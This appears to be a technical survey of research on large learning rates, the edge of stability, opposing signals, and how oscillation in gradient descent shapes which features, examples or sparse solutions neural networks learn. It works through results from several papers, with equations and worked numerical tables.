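Images picked for having the largest changes will show large swings, but they need not have anything in common. Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted them into groups by eye, without formally defining a feature or an outlier, though they also show unsorted samples from several networks. The images in the groups they chose also had much larger gradients than random training images, and their losses curved much more steeply along the sharpest direction of the overall loss.

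### How a balance turns into a spike

Suppose the label is $+1$ for planes and $-1$ for birds, both groups are equally common against a blue sky, and the network has not yet learned anything that tells them apart. If the sky contributes $a$ to the output, the squared losses on the two groups are $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+a)^2$. Their average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a^2),$$

which is lowest at $a = 0$, where the two gradients cancel. If a step carries $a$ to 0.5, the loss on planes falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and the loss on birds rises to 1.125. The gradient from the birds is now three times as large as the one from the planes, so the next step pushes $a$ back. If the curvature is above the stability threshold, $a$ ends up further from zero on the other side.

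Two such groups create the same balance under cross-entropy.

These swings can go unnoticed in the average loss for a long time. If 1% of the training images show sky, a swing of $a = 1$ adds only 0.005 to the average loss, whereas a swing of $a = 10$ adds 0.5. Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that opposing signals directly cause the edge of stability, and that the training loss spikes intermittently when the swings on a few groups become large enough to show in the average.

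To explain why the curvature rises in the first place, they analyse a linear network with two layers. Its output is $c\,(b \cdot x + b_o \cdot x_o)$, where $x$ holds useful inputs and $x_o$ is an opposing signal that appears in a small fraction of examples. The true answer depends on the size of $x_o$ but not on its sign. No linear network can represent that, so the best choice is $b_o = 0$. With $K$ for the strength of the opposing signal and $\beta$ for the correct weights on $x$, the average loss is

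$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\|cb - \beta\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}K\big(c^2\|b_o\|^2 + 1\big).$$

One step of gradient descent makes the changes

$$b_o \leftarrow (1 - \eta K c^2)\,b_o, \qquad c \leftarrow c + \eta\, b \cdot (\beta - cb) - \eta K \|b_o\|^2 c.$$

The network first shrinks $b_o$ almost to zero, then learns the useful inputs, partly by raising $c$. But $c$ also multiplies the opposing signal, so raising it increases the curvature along $b_o$, which is $Kc^2$. Rosenfeld and Risteski prove that if $K$ is large enough, the sharpness starts between $K$ and $3K$, falls, and later reaches at least $\tfrac{5}{8}\|\beta\|K$. Their theorem requires $\|\beta\|$ to exceed 4.8, so this lower bound is more than $3K$.

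Once $Kc^2$ exceeds $2/\eta$, $b_o$ changes sign at every step and grows. The last term in the update of $c$ then becomes large and lowers $c$ until the oscillation dies out. Damian and colleagues describe this self-stabilisation. The network can still fit the useful inputs because only the product $cb$ matters, so a larger $b$ can make up for a smaller $c$. Rosenfeld and Risteski show the oscillation in simulations but prove only the rise in sharpness that leads to it.

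*A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves more for a similar network with two inputs. The network's output is $c\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$. The correct answer is $x_2$, and the irrelevant input $x_1$ has at least 10,000 times the variance of $x_2$. The paper uses a version of gradient descent that also limits the size of $b_1$. It proves that for a range of large learning rates and starting weights, the sharpest direction stays close to the direction of $b_1$ and the training loss eventually converges to zero. The spikes in the loss come from $b_1$, while $b_2$, the weight on the weak feature, grows at every step.

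This theorem shows that oscillation along a strong feature need not disturb the learning of a weak one, but not that the weak feature needs the oscillation. The strong feature here is unrelated to the label, so it can't fit the label and leave the weak feature without a gradient, and a small learning rate would also learn $x_2$ eventually. The oscillation may even slow the weak feature's growth for the same total of learning rate times steps, because it limits $c$, and the gradient for $b_2$ is proportional to $c$. In the one-example model of Lu and colleagues, by contrast, the strong feature fits the label by itself, and the weak one stops growing unless the oscillation continues.

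### Whether the network comes to rely less on the feature

Rosenfeld and Risteski tested their account by giving the ResNet a solid sky-blue image. Early in training, the norm of the network's internal representation of this image grew rapidly. The predicted probabilities then began to swing between "plane" and other classes, and the norm slowly declined over the following steps. They saw similar patterns with other colours and with a picture of grass, though the decline was much smaller in an 11-layer VGG network.

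They also trained the VGG network at a very small learning rate and compared it with a rate of 0.1. The norms for the two rates stayed close together until the run at 0.1 reached the edge of stability. After that, they slowly declined at 0.1 but kept growing at the small rate. (The text gives the small rate as 0.0005, but the captions of four of the six plots give 0.005.)

This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence that a large learning rate reduces reliance on a strong feature in real photographs. But the norm of a representation measures only how strongly the network responds to blue. Testing the network on planes without sky, or on birds in front of sky, would measure how much its answers depend on blue. Mechanisms other than oscillation can also reduce the response. With the optimiser Adam, the norms fell quickly and the oscillation soon ended.

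A weaker response to an opposing signal isn't always desirable. A network should learn to ignore blue sky, because it doesn't make an object a plane. But wheels are useful for separating cars and trucks from animals, even though they can't separate cars from trucks. The oscillation depends on whether the groups that share a feature have different labels, as they do for both sky and wheels.

None of these experiments removed the groups to see whether the oscillation stopped. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports a related intervention, in which ignoring 0.2% of the tokens, chosen for their unusually high loss, eliminated the major spikes in a language model with 162 million weights. Ignoring them also consistently slowed the fall of the training loss, so these tokens were not simply bad data. This supports the idea that a small part of the data drives the spikes, but the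 tokens followed no systematic pattern, and the experiment does not show that they formed opposing groups.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) measures the opposition directly by comparing the gradient from examples that agree with a shortcut with the gradient from examples that contradict it. In one-layer models that remained trapped by the shortcut, the cosine between the two gradients stayed near $-0.9$ throughout training, so opposing gradients alone don't force a network to find a better feature. In the runs that learned the general rule, the final cosine was closer to zero, for example $-0.14$ compared with $-0.62$ in the runs that did not.

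### Four groups and a split run

If the oscillation involves some examples more than others, it may also help the network learn some more than others. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared loss and full-batch gradient descent.

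The researchers followed four groups of 50 images each. Typical examples lie close to the average image of their class. Boundary examples have about equal numbers of neighbours from the two classes. Mislabelled examples are typical images whose labels the researchers swapped. Atypical examples are typical images that the researchers shifted away from the other class by adding or subtracting three times the difference between the two class averages. These shifted images kept their correct labels, but they are synthetic, and some of their pixel values lie outside the range of a real image.

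Kwag and colleagues began training at a learning rate of 0.01, where the stability threshold is 200. When the sharpness reached 200, they split the run into two copies. One continued at 0.01 and stayed at the edge of stability. The other continued at 0.005, which raised its threshold to 400, so it trained stably until its sharpness reached 400. They compared the copies at equal values of the learning rate times the number of steps, so that the first copy would not be further along in training just because it took larger steps.

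The copies had identical weights up to the split, and full-batch training involves no randomness, so the difference between them must come from the change in learning rate. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of networks trained at different rates from the beginning. The table gives the median alignment of each group's gradient with the sharpest direction shortly after the threshold was reached, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the group had a lower loss in the copy that stayed at the edge:

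| Group | Alignment, squared loss | Gains at the edge, squared loss | Gains at the edge, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 0.68 | yes | no |
| Mislabelled | 0.47 | yes | yes |
| Boundary | 0.09 | no | no |
| Typical | 0.02 | no | no |

For the mislabelled group, a gain means that the network fits the wrong labels better.

Kwag and colleagues explain the pattern by extending the analysis of Damian and colleagues to single groups. At the edge of stability, gradient descent on average follows the loss gradient with an added push towards lower sharpness,

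$$-\nabla L - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\nabla S, \qquad \alpha = -\langle \nabla L, \nabla S \rangle, \quad \beta = \|\nabla S\|^2,$$

where $S$ is the sharpness. The copy with the halved rate follows $-\nabla L$ alone. If $\ell_k$ is the average loss on group $k$ and $\tau$ is the learning rate times the number of steps since the split, the two copies soon differ by

$$\ell_k^{\text{halved}} - \ell_k^{\text{edge}} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\langle \nabla \ell_k, \nabla S \rangle\,\tau.$$

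A group gains at the edge if the changes that lower the sharpness also lower its loss. The formula also implies that the training set as a whole loses, because the average of $\langle \nabla \ell_k, \nabla S \rangle$ over all the examples is $\langle \nabla L, \nabla S \rangle = -\alpha$, which is negative as long as ordinary descent would raise the sharpness. So when some groups gain, the others lose more in total.

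### Gradients that point the same way

The quantity $\langle \nabla \ell_k, \nabla S \rangle$ is expensive to compute, so Kwag and colleagues mostly use a substitute. With $e$ for the sharpest direction, they measure

$$(\nabla \ell_k \cdot e)^2 = \|\nabla \ell_k\|^2 \cos^2\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the group's gradient and $e$. A group has a large value only if its gradient is both well aligned with the sharpest direction and not close to zero. Kwag and colleagues argue that a group needs both properties to gain, and they ran an experiment on each.

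A further experiment removed the alignment by pushing every atypical image the same distance as before but in its own random direction. The median distance from the class average hardly changed (70.3 instead of 69.4), but the group's alignment collapsed, the squared projection fell by a factor of about ten, and most of the differences between the two copies disappeared. To produce most of these differences, the images therefore have to be atypical in the same way, so that their gradients add up instead of cancelling.

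The random directions also changed how easily the network could fit the images, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. In a smaller test by Kwag and colleagues with two-dimensional inputs, the network had already fitted the atypical examples that shared a direction by the time it reached the edge of stability. The loss on atypical examples with random directions was still at least a hundred times higher. In that test, sharing a direction helped the network fit the group before the edge of stability could have any effect.

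Alignment alone also can't determine whether a group gains or loses. Two opposing groups have gradients along the same line in opposite directions, so both can have a $\cos^2\theta_k$ close to 1, but the part of $\langle \nabla \ell_k, \nabla S \rangle$ that comes from the sharpest direction $e$ has opposite signs for the two groups. Kwag and colleagues checked alignment as a substitute for this inner product by also computing the inner product exactly for the groups they studied. The two gave similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.81, and picked the same leading group at 77% of the checkpoints, compared with 25% by chance. The inner product nearly always had the same sign as its part along $e$ for atypical and mislabelled examples, but only 76% of the time for boundary examples.

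To see whether atypical images are linked to the sharpest direction without synthetic examples, they measured alignment for each of the 10,000 training images. The rank correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment was $-0.11$ before the edge of stability and 0.39 at the edge. The latter is a moderate correlation, accounting for about 15% of the variation in ranks. Later in training, the correlation became negative as the typical images became more aligned than the atypical ones. These measurements cover only alignment, so they do not show that the naturally atypical images had lower losses as a result.

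### Why the loss function changes who gains

Kwag and colleagues repeated the split on the same data with cross-entropy loss to vary the size of the gradient. The atypical group's gradient still pointed along the sharpest direction, but its squared projection onto that direction fell by orders of magnitude. Only the mislabelled group now gained from staying at the edge of stability; the atypical group no longer did.

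Cross-entropy gives almost no gradient on examples the network classifies correctly with high confidence. If the network's output for such an example is 5, swapping the label makes the gradient about 150 times as large. A mislabelled typical image keeps its large gradient until the network memorises it, because its label contradicts everything else the network has learned about such images.

Squared loss also has no gradient on an example that the network fits exactly, but the atypical images kept large residuals in these runs, possibly because of how the researchers made them. Moving a picture of a truck further away from the cars should make the network's output for "truck" too large. Squared loss penalizes an output that overshoots the label, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the output for the correct class grows. If this is what happened, the network lowered the loss on the atypical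 images by responding less strongly to the average difference between cars and trucks, much as Rosenfeld and Risteski's ResNet came to respond less to blue.

### Robustness, shifted data and more classes

With pictures of cats and dogs, the boundary examples were further from their class averages than the atypical ones, dominated the sharpest direction, and now gained most at the edge. When Kwag and colleagues shifted the atypical images by ten times the difference between the class averages instead of three, the atypical group gained most again. The same network and learning rate can therefore favour different examples depending on the rest of the training set.

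They used this pair of data sets to look for effects on test images:

| Group that dominates the sharpest direction | Accuracy on altered boundary images | Loss on strongly shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | better at the edge | better with the halved rate |
| Atypical | better with the halved rate | better at the edge |

The altered images were 50 boundary examples from the test set, with small pixel changes chosen to make the network fail. The shifted images were test-set counterparts of the atypical group, moved different distances along the same line. In both tests, staying at the edge helped on the kind of image that had dominated during training.

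Each result comes from a single run, and Kwag and colleagues call them preliminary. On 50 images, one changed answer moves accuracy by two percentage points. The shift also exaggerates a difference the network had already seen in training, so it is neither an absent-feature test nor a conflicting-feature test.

Which examples gained most at the edge of stability also depended on the network. In a convolutional network, both atypical and mislabelled examples gained, but in a small ResNet the mislabelled ones gained most. The effect was weaker when the split came long after the sharpness had levelled off. This fits Barsbey and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit of a large learning rate on CIFAR-10 came from using it in the first 1,000 steps.

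The gain for atypical examples disappeared with more classes. On small ImageNet pictures with two or three classes, atypical examples gained from staying at the edge and every other group, including the mislabelled one, lost. With five or ten classes, all four groups did better with the halved learning rate. Kwag and colleagues attribute this to several sharp directions competing, so that no group dominates the sharpest direction. With ten classes, the mislabelled examples supplied about 25% of the gradient norm but only 3% of the alignment. The network had also largely fitted the atypical examples by the time it reached the threshold. Results from two classes may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary image classifiers, which often have ten or a thousand.

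### Wrong labels and useful exceptions

A large learning rate favours groups of training examples whose gradients are large and point along the sharpest direction, whether the cause is a useful feature, an odd image or a wrong label. These experiments give no reason to expect it to favour weak features just because they are weak. In the car and truck experiment, it made the network fit wrong labels faster under both losses.

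Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018) compared learning rates of 0.2 and 0.02 on CIFAR images with many wrong labels. At 0.02, test accuracy rose early and then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. At 0.2, test accuracy stayed high for all 120 epochs. In a longer run, the rate started at 0.2 and was divided by ten after 200 epochs and again after 400. By the end, the network had fitted the wrong labels even at the highest noise level, so the large rate had only delayed memorisation.

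The disagreement may come from differences in the share of wrong labels and the use of random batches. The length of training can't explain it, because the run at 0.2 had ten times the product of learning rate and steps and still did not fit the wrong labels. Kwag and colleagues mislabelled 50 of 10,000 images, all of them typical of their class, and trained mostly on the full batch. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that a network trained on arithmetic problems with the full batch at first fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones, and that the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. The noise of small batches may prevent this kind of memorising, as it does in the model of Li and colleagues. But the atypical group still benefited most in one test by Kwag and colleagues with batches of 128, so random batches do not completely remove the selective effect.

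A mislabelled example and a bias-conflicting one can look the same early in training, because in both the strong feature indicates one class and the label another, and the gradient stays large until the network fits the exception. The network can fit bias-conflicting examples by learning the weak feature they share, but it can fit randomly mislabelled ones only by memorising them. In the six artificial data sets of Barsbey and colleagues, the core feature determined every label, so extra weight on the exceptions favoured learning that feature. If 2.5% of the labels in Colored MNIST were wrong, in addition to the 2.5% of examples whose colour conflicts with the digit, about half of the confident errors would push the network to memorise wrong labels.

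## Models in which the effect of a large learning rate can be proved, 2022 to 2026

Changing the learning rate of an image classifier changes the step length, the noise and the curvature together, so it is hard to tell which matters. Some models are small enough for researchers to calculate what a larger rate does to the weights. In these models, a larger rate can add features, remove them, or only change how fast the network reaches the same solution, depending on the data and the batches.

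### A single large step

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, study a network that takes one full-batch step on squared loss. The network has $N$ neurons and the output

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i, x\rangle),$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth activation function. The inputs are Gaussian, and the numbers of examples, input dimensions and neurons grow in fixed proportion. Gradient descent moves the weights $w_i$ once. Ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty, then fits the output weights $a_i$ on fresh examples. The test error therefore shows how much that one step improved the features.

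The step moves every neuron along nearly the same line. It adds approximately

$$\eta\,\mu_1 a_i\, b, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j x_j,$$

to $w_i$, where $\mu_1$ is a constant that depends on $\sigma$. The vector $b$ is the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, so it points partly along the linear part of the function that produced the labels. Since $a_i$ has a typical size of $1/\sqrt N$, the step changes a neuron's response to a new input by about $\eta/\sqrt N$. With 10,000 neurons, this is about 0.01 at $\eta = 1$ and about 1 at $\eta = 100$.

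Ba and colleagues prove that if $\eta$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, the trained features do better than random ones but no better than the best linear function of the input. For example, if the target function is the ReLU of the input's component along one direction, the best linear function has a mean squared error of 0.091. If $\eta$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$, the trained features can beat the best linear function for some target functions.

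Features of higher degree appear at rates in between, which Moniri and colleagues study in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*. A rough estimate gives the scale for each degree. Expand $\sigma$ in powers of the shift $\eta\mu_1 a_i\langle b, x\rangle$. The term of degree $k$ contains $\langle b, x\rangle^k$ and has a size of about $(\eta/\sqrt N)^k$. This is small for a single neuron, but the term forms one consistent pattern across all neurons and examples. With about as many examples as neurons, the largest singular value of that pattern is about $N(\eta/\sqrt N)^k$, compared with about $\sqrt N$ for the random part of the responses. The feature of degree $k$ therefore stands out from the noise once

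$$\eta \gtrsim N^{(k-1)/(2k)}.$$

For 10,000 neurons, leaving out constant factors, this gives:

| Degree of the feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit for high degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate needed | 1 | 10 | 22 | 32 | 100 |

There is only one step here, so a larger rate adds features without any oscillation. But all of these features are powers of the same quantity, $\langle b, x\rangle$. In the data of Lu and colleagues, with the proportions of their simulation, $b$ is about $0.875\,\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}$. Its component along the strong feature is more than four times as long as its component along the weak one, and changing $\eta$ does not alter that ratio. A feature with no linear relation to the label, such as the parity of a string of bits, does not contribute to $b$. The result concerns which functions of a direction the network can learn, not whether it learns a strong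 or a weak feature.

### A bias that small steps leave too high

Overshooting can make a difference in a network with only three trainable numbers. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, use three training points, $x = -1, 0, 1$, with labels $+1, -1, +1$. No linear function of $x$ classifies all three correctly. Their network has two ReLU neurons:

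$$f(x) = [wx + b]_+ + [-wx + b]_+ + g, \qquad [s]_+ = \max(0, s).$$

They train $w$, $b$ and $g$ by full-batch gradient descent on the total logistic loss. (Here $b$ is the bias of the two neurons.)

Every correct classifier has $|w| > |b|$. If $b$ is larger than $|w|$, both neurons are active at all three points, so the terms $wx$ and $-wx$ cancel and the output at each point is $c = 2b + g$. The lowest loss the network can then reach is $\log\tfrac{27}{4} \approx 1.91$, at $c = \log 2$. The gradient for $w$ is zero, so $w$ stays fixed and the network can leave this region only if $b$ falls below $|w|$. Ahn and colleagues had studied a similar network in *Learning threshold neurons via the edge of stability* (2023). According to Nguyen and colleagues, it focuses on the role of large learning rates early in training, when the bias falls rapidly.

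The update rules show why the learning rate matters. Let $p = 1/(1+e^{-c})$ be the probability that the network gives to the label $+1$. As long as $b > |w|$, each step makes the changes

$$b \leftarrow b - 2\eta(3p - 2), \qquad g \leftarrow g - \eta(3p-2).$$

The combination $b - 2g$ never changes, so with small steps the bias comes to rest at

$$b = \tfrac{1}{5}\,(2\log 2 + b_0 - 2g_0).$$

Suppose training starts at $w = 0.8$, $b = 1.2$ and $g = -1.2$. At a small learning rate, $b$ falls to 0.997 and stops. Because $b$ is still above 0.8, the loss stays at 1.91 however long training lasts. The curvature at this point is $10/3$, which puts the stability threshold at $\eta = 0.6$. At $\eta = 0.7$, the first step overshoots and moves $b$ to 0.772. The neurons now respond differently to the three points, and $w$ begins to receive a gradient.

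Nguyen and colleagues prove that a network in the region $|w| > |b|$ stays there if $\eta \le 1$ and $2g < |w| + b$. After the step at $\eta = 0.7$, $g$ is $-1.41$, so the condition holds and the loss goes to zero. But at a rate above about 3.3, the first step would take $b$ below $-0.8$, which switches off both neurons at all three points. $w$ and $b$ would then have no gradient, so training could never recover.

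The proof covers learning rates above the stability threshold. Once a network stays in the region with a constant rate, its loss after $t$ steps is about $5/(\eta t)$, and its output approaches

$$f(x) \approx (2|x| - 1)\log(\eta t) + (1 - |x|)\log 3.$$

At every such rate, the boundary between the classes ends up at $|x| = \tfrac12$, halfway between the points. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for some starting weights inside the region, a very large rate causes a catapult, in which the loss rises to the order of $\eta$ and then becomes exponentially small within two to five updates. Earlier proofs about training two-layer networks from initialisation with large steps had assumed that a linear function could separate the classes.

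This model supports part of the claim about weak features, because a large learning rate can let the network learn a feature that would have no gradient at a small rate. But the model has no stronger feature, and the test points are the training points, so the result doesn't show which of two features a network would rely on.

### Linear classifiers and the maximum margin

The learning rate also leaves the final direction unchanged in ordinary linear classification. As Nguyen and colleagues recount, Wu and colleagues proved in 2023 that gradient descent on logistic loss converges to the max-margin direction at any constant learning rate if the classes are linearly separable and the examples nearest the boundary meet a further condition. So if the max-margin solution relies on a shortcut, as in the example of Puli and colleagues, the linear model will eventually rely on it too.

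Training stops after a finite time, however, and Puli and colleagues had suggested that large steps might keep a network from getting there. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, show how this can happen. They begin with the loss $e^{-x}y^2$, which has two weights, $x$ and $y$. Increasing $x$ lowers the curvature, and $y$ is the weight that oscillates. One step of gradient descent gives

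$$x \leftarrow x + \eta e^{-x}y^2, \qquad y \leftarrow y\,(1 - 2\eta e^{-x}).$$

Starting from $x = 0$ and $y = 0.1$, a learning rate of 4 produces these values:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 0.04 | 1.92 | 14.73 |
| $y$ | 0.1 | −0.7 | 4.68 | −0.79 |
| Loss | 0.01 | 0.47 | 3.20 | 0.0000003 |

The wide swing in $y$ moves $x$ so far that the loss almost vanishes. The gradient is then almost zero too, so $y$ stays near $-0.79$, about eight times its starting size. At a learning rate of 0.1, $y$ would have shrunk towards zero by about 20% per step.

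In the separable classification problems that Tarmoun and colleagues analyse, the max-margin direction corresponds to $x$ and the directions perpendicular to it to $y$. Large steps can leave, or even enlarge, a component of the weights in those perpendicular directions. This component persists at any finite time, although the overall direction of the weights converges. The conjecture of Puli and colleagues is therefore plausible for linear models. But the analysis gives no reason for the remaining component to point towards the core feature, so staying away from the maximum margin need not reduce reliance on a shortcut.

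### Which coefficients oscillation penalises

With squared loss, many solutions can fit the training data exactly, and the learning rate can affect which one gradient descent finds. The diagonal linear networks that Andriushchenko and colleagues trained make it possible to work out how. In these networks, the coefficient of input $j$ is $\beta_j = p_j q_j$, where the trainable weights start at $p_j = \sqrt2\,\epsilon$ and $q_j = 0$. The networks have more coefficients than training examples.

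Let $z_j$ be the learning rate multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to $\beta_j$. One step changes the weights by

$$p_j \leftarrow p_j - z_j q_j, \qquad q_j \leftarrow q_j - z_j p_j,$$

and squaring and subtracting gives

$$p_j^2 - q_j^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1 - z_j^2)\,(p_j^2 - q_j^2).$$

With infinitely small steps, this difference never changes. With finite steps, it shrinks or grows by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient but not on its sign. The accumulated change is called the Gain:

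$$Q_j = -\sum_t \log\big|1 - z_{j,t}^2\big|.$$

Even and colleagues (2023) proved a result that Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, restate and extend. If training converges to an exact fit, the solution is the one that minimises a certain penalty among all exact fits. For a small starting scale $\epsilon$, the penalty on coefficient $j$ is approximately

$$\tfrac12|\beta_j|\left(\log\frac{2|\beta_j|}{\epsilon^2} - 1 + Q_j\right) + \tfrac12 D_j\beta_j.$$

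Sanyal and colleagues single out the last term, the Drift. With no Gain or Drift, the penalty is close to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which favours sparse solutions. An equal Gain on every coefficient acts like a smaller $\epsilon$ and favours sparsity even more. But if the Gain is concentrated on the few nonzero coefficients of the sparse solution, its penalty rises, and training may find a denser solution.

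Batch size affects how evenly the Gain is spread. Suppose the correct solution has five coefficients equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and the training set has 100 examples with independent standard Gaussian inputs. For moderate steps, the Gain grows by about $z_j^2$ per step. At the start of training, the average squared gradients are:

| Batch | Correct coefficients | Other coefficients | Ratio |
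|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 1.06 | 0.05 | 21 |
| One example | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |

The full-batch gradient is already mostly concentrated on the correct coefficients, so they receive most of the Gain. The gradient from a single example is spread over all its inputs. A large learning rate therefore penalises the sparse solution in full-batch descent, but in SGD it lowers the effective starting scale almost evenly. This calculation covers only the first step, though it agrees with the experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which large steps found sparse solutions with random batches but generally not with the full batch.

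The Drift can counteract the Gain. It is the sum

$$D_j = \sum_t \left(\log\left|\frac{1 + z_{j,t}}{1 - z_{j,t}}\right| - 2z_{j,t}\right),$$

and each term has the sign of $z_{j,t}$ as long as $z_{j,t}$ is not too large. When the gradient keeps pushing a coefficient upwards, $z_j$ and $D_j$ are negative, which makes a positive coefficient cheaper. In an oscillation the sign alternates. A step with $z = -0.9$ adds 1.66 to the Gain and $-1.14$ to the Drift. A following step with $z = 0.9$ adds another 1.66 to the Gain but cancels the Drift. Sanyal and colleagues prove that the Drift builds up while the gradients keep their signs and nearly stops changing once consecutive gradients reverse.

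They illustrate the competition with two equations and three unknowns:

$$\sqrt2\,\beta_1 + \beta_3 = B, \qquad \sqrt2\,\beta_2 + \beta_3 = B.$$

The sparse solution sets $\beta_3 = B$ and the other coefficients to zero. A denser one sets $\beta_3 = 0$ and $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = B/\sqrt2$, which makes the sum of absolute coefficients 41% larger. By symmetry, the gradient for $\beta_3$ is always $\sqrt2$ times as large as each of the other two, so its Gain grows about twice as fast. Long oscillation can therefore give the sparse solution the larger penalty. In another small demonstration, training at a learning rate of 0.4 reached the edge of stability and found a less sparse solution than training at 0.3, which stayed below the edge.

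For general data, Sanyal and colleagues bound the error in the recovered coefficients. If $\beta^*$ is the sparse solution and $a_j = \epsilon^2 e^{-Q_j}$, then

$$\|\hat\beta - \beta^*\|_1 \le (1 + c)\,A\,\sinh\big(cR + D_{\max}\big).$$

Here $A$ is the sum of $a_j$ over the coefficients that should be zero, $D_{\max}$ is the largest absolute Drift among them, and $R$ is the largest value of $|\operatorname{arsinh}(\beta_j^*/a_j) + D_j|$ among the others. The constant $c$ depends on the data. Gain on the coefficients that should be zero reduces $A$ and improves the bound, while Gain on the others raises $R$ and weakens it. The theorem assumes that training converges, which Even and colleagues prove only for learning rates too small to cover the edge of stability.

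The same penalty applies to strong and weak features. If each has its own pair of weights, the strong feature has the larger gradient on an example that contains both, so oscillation mainly penalises the strong feature and shifts some of the fit to the weak one. This supports the mechanism that Lu and colleagues describe. The shift does not depend on which feature is reliable, so a large learning rate in full-batch gradient descent can hurt when the feature with the larger gradient is the correct one. Sanyal and colleagues therefore modify gradient descent to distribute the Gain differently, and report that this improves sparse recovery at large learning rates where ordinary gradient descent and SGD fail.

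### Close to the largest usable rate

These predictions about which solution training finds become less useful as the rate approaches the point of divergence. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, study full-batch descent on $\tfrac12(\langle p, q\rangle - y)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are vectors of trainable weights and $y$ is a fixed number. With $S = \|p\|^2 + \|q\|^2$ at the start, they prove that training converges from almost every starting point if the rate is below

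$$\eta^* = \min\left\{\frac{1}{|y|},\; \frac{8}{S + \sqrt{S^2 - 16y(\langle p, q\rangle - y)}}\right\}$$

and fails to reach any minimum if the rate is above it. For $y = 0$, this becomes $4/S$, the same limit that Lewkowycz and colleagues found for catapults. For $y = 1$ and single weights starting at $p = 3$ and $q = 0$, the limit is 0.42.

Near this limit, tiny changes in the starting weights can change which minimum training reaches. In this problem, the sharpness of a minimum equals the squared length of its weights. Liang and Montúfar prove that random starting points from an arbitrarily small region at the boundary of convergence can end at minima of any possible sharpness below $2/\eta$. They also prove that the weights can become arbitrarily unbalanced. Hofmann's finding that oscillation makes two weights more equal therefore can't extend to every large rate.

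Liang and Montúfar report signs of the same chaos in deep ReLU networks trained on real data. An experiment that raises the learning rate until training diverges may therefore give erratic results at rates close to divergence, even if more moderate rates have a consistent effect. A single run close to divergence would be weak evidence about which features large rates favour.

### New examples and repeated examples

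A large learning rate can also help for a reason unrelated to competing minima. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) analyse linear regression with squared loss and batches of one example. Each of the $n$ training inputs contains the same signal, of size $\sqrt\gamma$, and its own nuisance vector of length $\sqrt d$. The nuisance vectors are mutually perpendicular, and every training label is 1. Test inputs are Gaussian, with variance $\gamma$ in the signal direction and 1 in each nuisance direction, and each label is the input's signal component divided by $\sqrt\gamma$.

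In the main numerical example, $n = 100$, $\gamma = 100$ and $d = 50{,}000$. The signal makes up 0.2% of the squared length of a training input. As in the proof of Li and colleagues, a model can fit the examples largely through their noise and learn too little of the signal they share.

When SGD reaches an example for the first time, the weights have no component along that example's nuisance vector, so only the signal affects the prediction. Each step therefore multiplies the remaining error in the signal by $1 - \eta\gamma$, which is stable for $\eta < 2/\gamma = 0.02$. If the example comes up again, the weights already contain its nuisance vector. A step then multiplies the example's residual by $1 - \eta(\gamma + d)$, which is stable only for $\eta$ below about 0.00004. A learning rate between these limits can be stable for new examples but unstable for repeated ones.

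After one pass, the test error is exactly

$$(1-\eta\gamma)^{2n} + \frac{d\,\eta}{\gamma(2 - \eta\gamma)}\Big(1 - (1-\eta\gamma)^{2n}\Big).$$

The first term comes from signal that the model has not yet learned, and the second from the nuisance vectors it has absorbed. The formulas of Ranade and Sahai give these mean squared errors:

| Predictor | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 | 1 |
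| One pass at $\eta = 0.00001$ | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Smallest weights that fit the training data exactly | 0 | 0.70 |
| One pass at $\eta = 0.0002$ | 23.7 | 0.067 |
| Best combination of the training inputs | 22.2 | 0.048 |

The larger rate gives a lower test error, but its training error is far worse than that of a model that always outputs zero. Every training prediction overshoots its label because the step needed to learn the signal is about ten times the step that would fit a single example. The nuisance part of a test input is unrelated to that of the training inputs, so the overshoots nearly average out. Ranade and Sahai prove that, over a range of sample sizes, any model formed as a combination of the training inputs must have a high training error if its test error is low.

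A second pass at $\eta = 0.0002$ would ruin this result, because repeating an example multiplies its residual by about $-9$. In the mechanism of Lu and colleagues, by contrast, the weak feature grows because training repeats the same examples. Ranade and Sahai note that Lu and colleagues' theorem depends on the assumption that residuals persist. They distinguish their own mechanism from both this oscillation and the catapult, because it needs neither reused data nor a change in curvature.

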